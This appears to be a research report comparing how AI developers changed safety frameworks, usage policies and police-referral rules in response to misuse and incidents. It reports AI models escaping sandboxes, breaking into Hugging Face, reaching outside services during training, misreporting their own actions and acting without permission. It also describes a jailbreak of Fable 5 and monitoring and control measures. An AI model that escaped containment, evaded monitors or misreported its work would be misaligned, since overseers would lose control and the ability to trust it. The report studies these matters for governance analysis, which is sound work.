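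The same case could also support keeping the entry. Anthropic concluded that GTG-1002 had substantially lowered the barriers to sophisticated attacks, and capability thresholds are meant to require safeguards before the worst harm occurs. Anthropic could set a threshold for attacks on power grids, for example, without treating every data theft as a catastrophe. The policy doesn't contain an argument against such a threshold. An explanation would fit in the Risk Reports, which must state how Anthropic chooses which catastrophic dangers to assess.

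The threshold for automated research covers cyberattacks indirectly. For models beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that no user, including one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which would include catastrophic hacking. However, Anthropic does not promise to follow this industry recommendation on its own, and it applies to models far more capable than the one GTG-1002 used.

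Anthropic has relied on forecasts in applying this threshold. Its definition in version 3.4 covers a doubling of the rate of AI progress, whether observed or expected, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. In November it nevertheless determined that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had relied on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

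Anthropic therefore declared one threshold met because of expected progress, but did not create another in response to actual intrusions. This difference may be justified if runaway AI research is much more dangerous than hacking, but then an observed case could affect the policy only if it suggested a risk of something far worse.

### New wording for novel weapons

The May 2026 change most resembles a recalibration that misuse might prompt, because Anthropic revised its descriptions of both the attacker and the help the attacker receives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set the threshold at models that significantly help attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, make weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes like COVID-19.

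Under the new wording, which version 3.4 retains, the model has to enable a well-resourced team to design, produce and release a novel weapon when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The model's effect is compared with what the team could do in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must now be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

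The new threshold is therefore harder to meet in one respect and easier in another. A model that sped up an expert team's work on an extremely deadly weapon might have met the old wording, but it would not meet the new one if the team still needed the specialist. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, might meet only the new wording.

Anthropic's stated reason was "to better track the threat model of concern". It did not say how it had learned that the old wording tracked the threat badly. Staff might have noticed the problem while applying the threshold to a new model, or outside experts might have pointed it out. Staff might also have seen trained scientists using Claude for worrying work. Anthropic published five such cases in September 2026, so some of its staff may have known about at least one of them in May.

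### Threat intelligence in Risk Reports

Version 3.4 mentions threat intelligence only once, as a way to check for jailbreaks related to non-novel weapons. Used this way, misuse is evidence about whether the safeguards hold, not about how many people attempt an attack or whether a threshold is in the right place.

Anthropic has to include capability and alignment tests in every Risk Report, but it has to include "other evidence" only "as appropriate". Misuse cases could go there or in the required discussion of how effective the safeguards are. Anthropic could therefore write a report that complies with the policy without counting the cases it had detected since the previous report, estimating how many it had missed, or explaining whether any case had changed its risk estimate.

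Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on that year's policy changes, including the new threshold for novel weapons. If a misuse case contributed to the new wording, this section would be an obvious place to mention it. The report also cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models as one reason to think severe, hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. That experience concerns how models behave rather than what customers do with them, but citing it shows that Anthropic accepts a track record as part of a risk assessment.

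Evidence from outside the company has also affected Anthropic's safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed its red-teaming goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with bug bounties held from April to September 2026 on its biological weapons classifiers. Bounty participants attack a system at the company's invitation, so their results are not observed misuse. Anthropic set the goal because it might in the future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than those it could currently simulate.

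### Whether misuse had an influence that Anthropic did not cite

The stated reasons don't mention misuse, but that is weak evidence that misuse had no influence. The people who draft the policy can read the company's misuse investigations, and one sentence in a changelog may leave out most of what they discussed. Anthropic might also avoid naming a case for legal reasons or to protect an investigation.

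Anthropic's silence is stronger evidence against influence if the company would probably have mentioned an influential case. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst sees a 30% chance that misuse influenced the new weapons wording. If Anthropic had a 50% chance of mentioning such an influence, its silence lowers the estimate to about 18%. If that chance was only 10%, the estimate falls only to about 28%. The 50% assumption is more reasonable for hacking, because Anthropic had already published detailed accounts of the cases and had less to hide.

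Anthropic removed the cyber entry from its policy, which is evidence that GTG-1002 did not lead it to adopt stricter rules. If the case had convinced the company that its policy underrated cyberattacks, it would probably have made the entry a threshold instead. However, staff may have examined the case, decided that such attacks were not catastrophic, and removed the entry partly for that reason, in which case misuse would have made the policy narrower.

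An explicit denial still depends on the company's honesty, but it is stronger evidence than silence because it is a definite claim that a leaked document or a former employee could contradict. When Anthropic delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he described the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard. The changelog includes no similar denial for the policy revisions.

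Internal records would be better evidence for either conclusion. The papers the board received before approving the May 2026 revision might show which evidence the drafters relied on, and earlier drafts could show whether the wording changed after a particular investigation. The outside review Anthropic commissions about once a year would probably not settle the matter, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. If the Long-Term Benefit Trust requested an outside review of a Risk Report, it could ask the reviewer to compare the report with the company's misuse files.

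For models under ASL-3, the 2025 policy required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and then to review its performance regularly. Examples included responses to jailbreak bounties and analysis of past use. If Anthropic had published those criteria, outsiders could have compared them with the misuse it later reported and asked why a case outside the range had not changed the policy. Version 3.4 has no equivalent requirement.

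## Whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks because of observed misuse

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks less often than Anthropic, and none is known to have cited a case of customer misuse as a reason. OpenAI came closest in August 2026, when it cited a real break-in as a reason to rewrite its framework, but its own models had carried out the break-in during testing. The coding rule is the same as for Anthropic.

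### OpenAI's first two versions

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). In the introduction, the company wrote that "practical experience with iterative deployment" had helped it improve its safety infrastructure. Iterative deployment means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them, so some of that experience presumably involved misuse. But the phrase could just as well refer to customer complaints about needless refusals.

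OpenAI's account of the second version is equally general. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the changes to the company's own testing, advice from outside experts and "lessons from the field". It lists six changes, none of which falls under observed misuse. Two concern which dangers OpenAI should track, so they count as threat-model changes. Two more, clearer capability levels and a new kind of report on safeguards, count as governance and wording. The expansion of automated tests counts as testing, and a clause about rivals' releases counts as competition.

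OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion was one of the disputed changes. In 2023 OpenAI tracked it alongside weapons and hacking, and would have rated a model Critical for being able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In 2025 OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI still had to deal with its own part.

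When OpenAI removed the persuasion category, it said it would instead handle the danger through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its continuing work to find and disrupt influence operations. The announcement includes no evidence about whether those operations had succeeded. If they had reached few people despite using capable models, OpenAI could have argued that persuasion was less dangerous than it had feared in 2023. A successful operation would have been a reason to keep the category.

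Most observed misuse would also be unlikely to meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new (beyond what existing tools allow) and either instantaneous or irremediable. Records of influence operations might help show that a danger is plausible and measurable. But propaganda and fraud usually do their damage gradually, so even very large total harm might not meet the last criterion.

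OpenAI did not cite misuse of any rival's model when it added the clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a system without comparable protections. It promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's even then. The clause requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk has changed, and observed misuse would help it do so. Strict refusals at OpenAI would prevent less harm if criminals moved to the unprotected system, but there would be little reason to relax them if most criminals stayed. The announcement doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

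### The Hugging Face break-in and the planned rewrite

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was unauthorised action by OpenAI's own models, so it does not count as observed misuse.

On 18 August OpenAI announced it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It cited the break-in and the preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber level, and said rapid progress in its internal research had made the work more urgent. This is the clearest known example of a developer deciding to revise its framework after a real-world event.

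The break-in's contribution is harder to judge. Axios reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. Astra alone would have made a rewrite due under OpenAI's earlier plans, which gives that account some support.

The causes of individual measures are easier to identify. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. On 7 August, after concluding that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. It also came to require its strictest security for work on Astra and on cyber models. OpenAI therefore seems to have isolated its research systems because of the break-in and required its strictest security because of Astra. Either could have led it to rewrite the framework.

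The break-in mainly exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. The company monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, which left out some tests with tools. According to Constantin, the model that escaped was unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

OpenAI also ran retrospective tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, but if that conclusion is right, the break-in gave it reason to use those safeguards internally as well and little reason to change what it applied to customers. OpenAI still added protections against misuse to Astra before release, but the Critical finding required stronger safeguards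 regardless of the break-in.

### What OpenAI had changed by November 2026

The August measures were mostly for containing and monitoring models during research. OpenAI began requiring stronger sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) and set up its networks so that compromising one machine would not be enough to reach the internet. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the break-in, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all tests that involve tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (small unit of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that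 the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Further changes followed in the autumn:

- In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
- At the end of September it published guidelines for safety cases in training and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes went ahead without permission, according to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.
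- On 1 October it resumed training its most capable models, now without internet access. It had stopped for 11 days after a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's configuration and reached an outside chatbot, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* report.
- In November it described a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. For frontier research, if Control Room itself breaks down, no model can run until it is working again.
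- Also in November, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research.

The September incident is some evidence that the changes helped. According to OpenAI's account in The Insider, the isolation failed but the monitor caught the model. The model that escaped in July had no monitor.

All these measures concern the behaviour of OpenAI's own models, as do the outside assessments, at least initially. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement, which describes the assessments as focusing on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said evaluators would have the same access as employees. Apollo's team of six will publish two reports after working inside OpenAI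 for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. An assessor studying whether customer misuse affected OpenAI's thresholds would need a different assignment, with access to abuse investigations and drafts of the framework.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants. The document's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

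Developers first try to avoid training bad behaviour into the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists steps such as checking training tasks for loopholes, penalising models that exploit them, and measuring how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its intentions.

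The next group of measures is based on the assumption that some models will misbehave anyway. Engineers use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. A live monitor alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically. Transcripts go into storage that nobody can overwrite, so investigators can rely on them later.

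A safety case built on these guidelines might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor will notice if it does, and that staff can stop it before it causes harm. The September incident would have disproved the first claim and supported the second. Engineers could then repair the network and test it again without discarding the whole case. OpenAI had apparently started working this way by November, when The Insider reported that every research task in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case.

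This differs from the safety case that Clymer and colleagues proposed for misuse, which depends on how long novices take to get past a released model's safeguards. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use by employees or customers. If a customer used a released model to extort hospitals, that would not directly contradict any claim about whether the next model could escape during training. But it might show that the developer had underestimated what its models can do, which would be a reason to strengthen the sandbox.

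In his post on GPT-6.1, thezvi writes that he isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but that fully implementing all of them would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

### Whether a new OpenAI framework exists

OpenAI is not known to have published a replacement for the April 2025 framework by the start of December 2026. The best evidence is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, which still assesses models in the 2025 Tracked Categories and by the High and Critical thresholds. Under these, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first publicly released model to be High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI was therefore still using the old definitions to help decide which safeguards a model needed three months after it announced the rewrite.

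Several other documents could be mistaken for the new framework. The Frontier Governance Framework came out in May 2026, before the break-in, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The guidelines on safety cases mention "a framework to codify these practices", which may be the new Preparedness Framework or something separate.

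On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a more ambitious proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want the industry to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI favours measuring ability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The main worry is loss of control, so misuse would again have little influence on where the limits were set.

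The delay matters because OpenAI has described its new practices mostly in blog posts. It could relax its monitoring without amending the framework, and outsiders who objected would have no clause to cite. When version 2 came out, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called it clearly better than the first but underspecified and inadequate, especially on misalignment. It said the sections on safeguards did not specify how much assurance OpenAI needed. The break-in supports the complaint about misalignment, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has addressed that complaint until it publishes the new text.

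### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, which Google expected to revise as it learned more. Version 2.0, published in February 2025, recommended how strongly to protect model weights at each threshold. It also added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Google attributed the update to work with outside experts and to its experience applying the first version to models such as Gemini 2.0.

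Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google based it on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and did not name a campaign in which anyone had used Gemini this way. Under the coding rule, the new threshold is a threat-model change.

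OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier. The two companies made opposite decisions about much the same danger, and neither cited a case of misuse. They may disagree less than their decisions suggest, because Google's threshold covers only severe harm, and OpenAI objected that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back into its rules through its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties. In this area, OpenAI has visibly changed what it assesses in response to legislation, but not in response to its published misuse investigations.

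Version 3.1, from April 2026, leaves updates after incidents optional. Google's 2025 framework already provided for such updates, and no misuse case is known to have prompted the April changes.

### Meta's two versions

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model was High risk if it gave significant uplift towards one of Meta's threat scenarios, and Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry one out. Meta would not release a High model until safeguards had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a Critical one.

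The second version, renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, changed the test for High from uplift to a substantial contribution. The network in its break-in scenario has weaker security than in the first version, but the scenario now includes a condition about harm.

No case of misuse is known to have prompted Meta's new wording. The weaker security requirement resembles what investigators had found, since attackers who used Claude often got in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. But Meta could have made the same change because the old scenario was hard to test, or because it wanted the scenario to depend on harm. Without drafts or a stated reason, the resemblance is weak evidence that Meta learned from those cases.

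Meta also had fewer cases of its own to learn from because it published the weights of its Llama models and could not monitor how people used private copies. Meta must update a public report after a major incident. Such an update might eventually document a link between misuse and a risk assessment, but it would not necessarily lead Meta to change its framework.

### The stated reasons compared

| Revision | Main reasons or changes | Category | Case of observed misuse cited |
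|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Testing, outside experts and "lessons from the field" | Threat model (2 changes), governance and wording (2), testing (1), competition (1) | None |
| OpenAI, rewrite announced in August 2026 | Break-in by its own models; test results for Astra | Unauthorised model action; testing | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 (February 2025) | Outside experts; experience of applying version 1.0 | Threat model; governance and wording | None |
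| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Research on manipulation; experience of applying earlier versions | Threat model | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Updates after incidents still optional | Not coded | None known |
| Meta, version 2 | New wording for thresholds and scenarios | Threat model | None known |

The categories fit these companies' revisions less well than those of Anthropic, which lists its changes item by item. The August 2026 rewrite needed its own category because a breach by a company's own model is neither a planned test result nor misuse.

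### Why companies rarely cite misuse

Timing partly explains the lack of citations in these revisions. OpenAI's only completed revision came out in April 2025, four months before Anthropic reported the extortion case and seven months before it reported GTG-1002. Google published version 3.0 only weeks after the extortion report and had probably drafted most of it before the report appeared. The lack of citations is therefore weak evidence of how the companies responded to the best-known AI-assisted intrusions. It is somewhat stronger evidence of how they responded to influence operations and fraud, which OpenAI was already investigating when it dropped persuasion from its framework.

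The frameworks' narrow scope probably best explains how they treat persuasion. OpenAI gave it as the reason, and the new criteria exclude harm that builds up slowly. Scope is a less convincing explanation for how they treat misuse that could weaken the protections against severe harm, such as adversarial distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of a developer's model without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy could help with cyberattacks that the original would refuse to assist, so by OpenAI's own argument distillation is relevant to severe risk.

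OpenAI responded to distillation with safeguards that combined classifiers, model training, API limits and investigations of coordinated attempts. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. OpenAI compares these protections to those it uses for biology and cybersecurity, but it did not announce a new threshold or category. That may have been sensible, since a developer that can block distillation directly has less need to rewrite its policy.

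Confidentiality could explain why a company leaves out the details of a case. It is a less convincing reason to mention no misuse at all, because a company could describe a pattern without naming a victim or revealing a method. OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face break-in, which was far more embarrassing than a criminal's misuse of a product. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI could hardly have kept a break-in at another company secret, while a provider is often the only one that knows about an abusive account.

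The people who investigate misuse may also have little contact with those who write the framework. OpenAI's decision to leave persuasion to misuse investigators and other teams fits this explanation. Constantin reports that OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team, which was responsible for the framework, in July 2026, a month before announcing the rewrite. But the Safety Advisory Group draws its members from several teams, so information about misuse has at least one way to reach the people who assess severe risks. At Google, researchers used the threat intelligence group's catalogue of real attempts to design DeepMind's cyber tests. Information did pass between teams there, but it had no known effect on the thresholds.

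Misuse may instead have had little influence. The frameworks are mainly about future dangers, and METR found that developers expected to update them as they understood the risks better and refined their evaluations. Tests may also have revealed more serious hacking capabilities than criminal misuse had. Once OpenAI's tests indicated that Astra might find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help, evidence that a criminal had done something easier with an older model would have added little to the Critical decision.

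OpenAI does acknowledge when observed failures change its tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how employees using a new long-running model had encountered failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole task. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in actual use. Because OpenAI publicly explained how these failures changed its tests, its silence about misuse as a reason for revising its framework is slightly stronger evidence that misuse has not had a comparable effect there.

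The replacement for the Preparedness Framework will be a better test of whether observed misuse influences OpenAI's revisions, because it will be the company's first since the extortion case and GTG-1002. Both cases are relevant to the High cyber threshold, which does not specify how many human approvals an automated operation may involve. OpenAI could clarify this in the new text and cite the two cases as the reason.

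## Changes made in usage policies, access rules and reporting to police

A company can respond to misuse by changing what customers may do, who may use a feature, or when its staff contact the police, all without revising its safety framework. Anthropic has twice cited misuse as a reason for rewriting its usage policy, which every customer must follow. xAI and OpenAI announced new measures soon after harm that made the news.

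### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's first threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025), covers four operations. In the most novel one, a commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. Claude decided which posts each account should like, share or ignore. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral. Another customer used Claude to improve tools for breaking into security cameras with leaked passwords, a third polished messages for a job scam, and a novice built malware that would normally take more skill. Anthropic banned the Claude accounts behind all four operations, but had not confirmed that the camera tools, the scam or the malware worked on a victim.

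On 15 August, 114 days later, Anthropic announced a new section of the policy listing prohibited ways of compromising computers, networks and infrastructure. It took effect a month later. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) gives the risks of more capable AI agents, including malware and cyberattacks, as the reason for the section, and cites the April report as evidence of those risks. Misuse was therefore one stated cause of the change, along with the new abilities of Anthropic's own products.

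The same update relaxed the rules on politics. Anthropic had banned all lobbying and campaign content, and users complained that this hindered policy research and civic education. The update narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Hacking cases with no confirmed success led to new prohibitions, but Anthropic mentioned none that resulted from the operation with the widest confirmed reach.

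Anthropic's usage policy gained a separate section on fake accounts in October 2026. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and invented news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but the restrictions were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section brings them together and covers both commercial and political deception.

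Anthropic also specified that its existing ban on weapons development covers the software and components that make a weapon work, as well as arming drones and other autonomous vehicles. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it added these details because people had tried to use its models for weapons instructions and control software. The policy now also specifies that customers may not track people without their consent, whether live or from data collected earlier, or use Claude to recommend whom the police should investigate or arrest. The misuse Anthropic had reported in September included surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

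The October update came no more than 37 days after that report. But Anthropic had disrupted some of the operations as early as December 2025, and it revises the policy every year, so the date may reflect the annual schedule more than any one case.

Anthropic published no measurement of either update's effect. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and later reported a figure of 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These totals don't isolate the effect of the new rules, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or regional restrictions, and because more users or better detection would also raise them. The new wording may matter most to honest customers who were unsure what Anthropic allowed, since Anthropic could already ban the operators in its April 2025 report before the cyber section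 existed.

### Grok's image editing and the EU ban

In January 2026, xAI faced widespread condemnation because people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of such images an hour.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers. According to DW, this was meant to keep anonymous users from abusing the tool, but subscribers could still make the images. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that five days later xAI announced that no one, including subscribers, could use the Grok account on X to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. xAI also blocked users from generating new images of this kind in places where they are illegal.

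The announcement described exactly the images that had caused the outcry, so the restrictions were clearly linked to misuse. It is less clear how much xAI was responding to the images themselves and how much to regulators. Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) connects the restrictions with official concern in California and Europe.

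The day after xAI announced the full restriction, The Washington Times (2026) wrote that, according to multiple reports, the block on undressing people in photographs was not yet working. xAI therefore took five days to announce the restriction, and longer to make it work if those reports were right.

After xAI's announcement, the European Union banned AI-generated intimate imagery, with effect from 2 December 2026. European concern about Grok came before the ban, so a connection is plausible. But it is not established, because people were making fake nude images with other software years before Grok could. Only the legislative record could show which cases lawmakers had in mind, and without that evidence the ban should not count as a documented response to Grok.

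Unlike xAI's own rule, a law also binds companies that would never have restricted their products voluntarily. xAI made part of its block depend on local law, so each new ban could also extend the block to more places.

### OpenAI's criteria for contacting the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and staff banned it for breaking the company's usage policy. They considered telling the police but decided against it because they saw no sign of credible and imminent planning. The account's owner later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The Gentle Light dates the shooting to 10 February 2026. Canada's federal police, the RCMP, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

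On 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). The criteria now allow for the possibility that a dangerous user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack in a conversation. Experts in mental health and behaviour help OpenAI assess difficult cases.

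O'Leary writes that OpenAI had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which almost certainly means before the shooting on 10 February. She does not name a case that prompted the change, so the best-known part of OpenAI's response has no documented link to misuse.

Other commitments in the letter do follow from the shooting, as O'Leary says. OpenAI promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, further work on the referral criteria with the Canadian government, and periodic reviews of how sensitive its automated detectors for violence should be. It also promised to get better at recognising banned users who come back, because once the shooter's name became public, it discovered a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

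The letter also followed political pressure. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that Canadian politicians had summoned OpenAI's leaders after press reports about the banned account. Ministers met the company two days before O'Leary wrote the letter. According to a headline in The Logic, the federal government threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes.

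OpenAI has not published any measured effect of its new referral criteria. O'Leary says that under them the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police. That is only one case, with an outcome already known, and it doesn't show how many harmless users the same criteria would flag. Suppose OpenAI refers 2,000 more people a year under the looser criteria, and four of them would otherwise have carried out an attack (both numbers are invented). The police might prevent four attacks, but OpenAI would also have passed on the private conversations of 1,996 people who were never going to hurt anyone. Whether the benefit justifies the harm depends on what the police do with referrals and whether people in distress stop confiding in ChatGPT. OpenAI promised transparency about its reports to the police, and figures on the number of referrals and their outcomes would make this much easier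 to judge.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 6:59 that evening, Pacific time.

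Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nobody reported an attack that used the method. The suspension followed a safeguard failure found by testers, so it was not a response to observed misuse.

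Anthropic disputed how serious the failure was. In a statement from the night of the suspension, quoted by Willison, it complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker very little uplift. Officials may still have worried about what other capabilities a bypass could expose, because Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled humans.

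Access resumed on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

After the episode Anthropic proposed that the industry score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
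- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

Developers would act immediately on the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first criterion and fall far short of justifying a model's worldwide withdrawal. But Anthropic drafted these criteria with its partners after losing access to its own product for almost three weeks, and it would benefit from a scheme that made such orders rarer. Agreeing on severity in advance is still a good idea, since neither companies nor governments had a shared standard for when to act.

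### The response times compared

| Change | Harm known beforehand | Time taken | Did the company name the cause? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber section (August 2025) | Hacking tools with no confirmed success | 114 days from the misuse report | Yes, with new capabilities | None published |
| Anthropic, deception, weapons and surveillance (October 2026) | Networks of fake accounts; surveillance systems; attempted weapons work | At most 37 days from the misuse report | Yes | None published |
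| xAI, Grok image editing (January 2026) | Thousands of sexualised images an hour | 5 days from the first restriction to the full one | It described the images it was blocking | Reports that the block did not work at first |
| OpenAI, commitments to Canada (February 2026) | Eight deaths | 16 days from the shooting | Yes | None published |
| Fable 5 suspension (June 2026) | None reported | 3 days from release | Yes, a reported bypass | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked after the fix |

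The times are only roughly comparable because each row counts from a different point. Anthropic's investigators knew about the misuse before they published it, so the company took longer than the table shows. OpenAI's 16 days are counted from the shooting. Its commitments came eight or nine months after it detected the account in June 2025, which would make it one of the slowest if counted from then.

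How quickly a change takes effect also depends on the kind of change. A company can switch off a feature in an afternoon, but Anthropic gave customers about a month's notice of each new policy and kept banning offenders under the old one in the meantime.

### Severity, frequency and public pressure

The Amazon bypass drew a faster response than the deaths in Tumbler Ridge, even though it had no known victims. It led to a model being taken offline within three days of the model's release. Possible harm explains that response better than harm already done, since officials were dealing with a model that had unusually strong hacking abilities.

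The frequency of misuse may have mattered for Grok, where the number of images was a large part of the scandal. It cannot explain the other quick responses, which followed a single shooter and a single research report.

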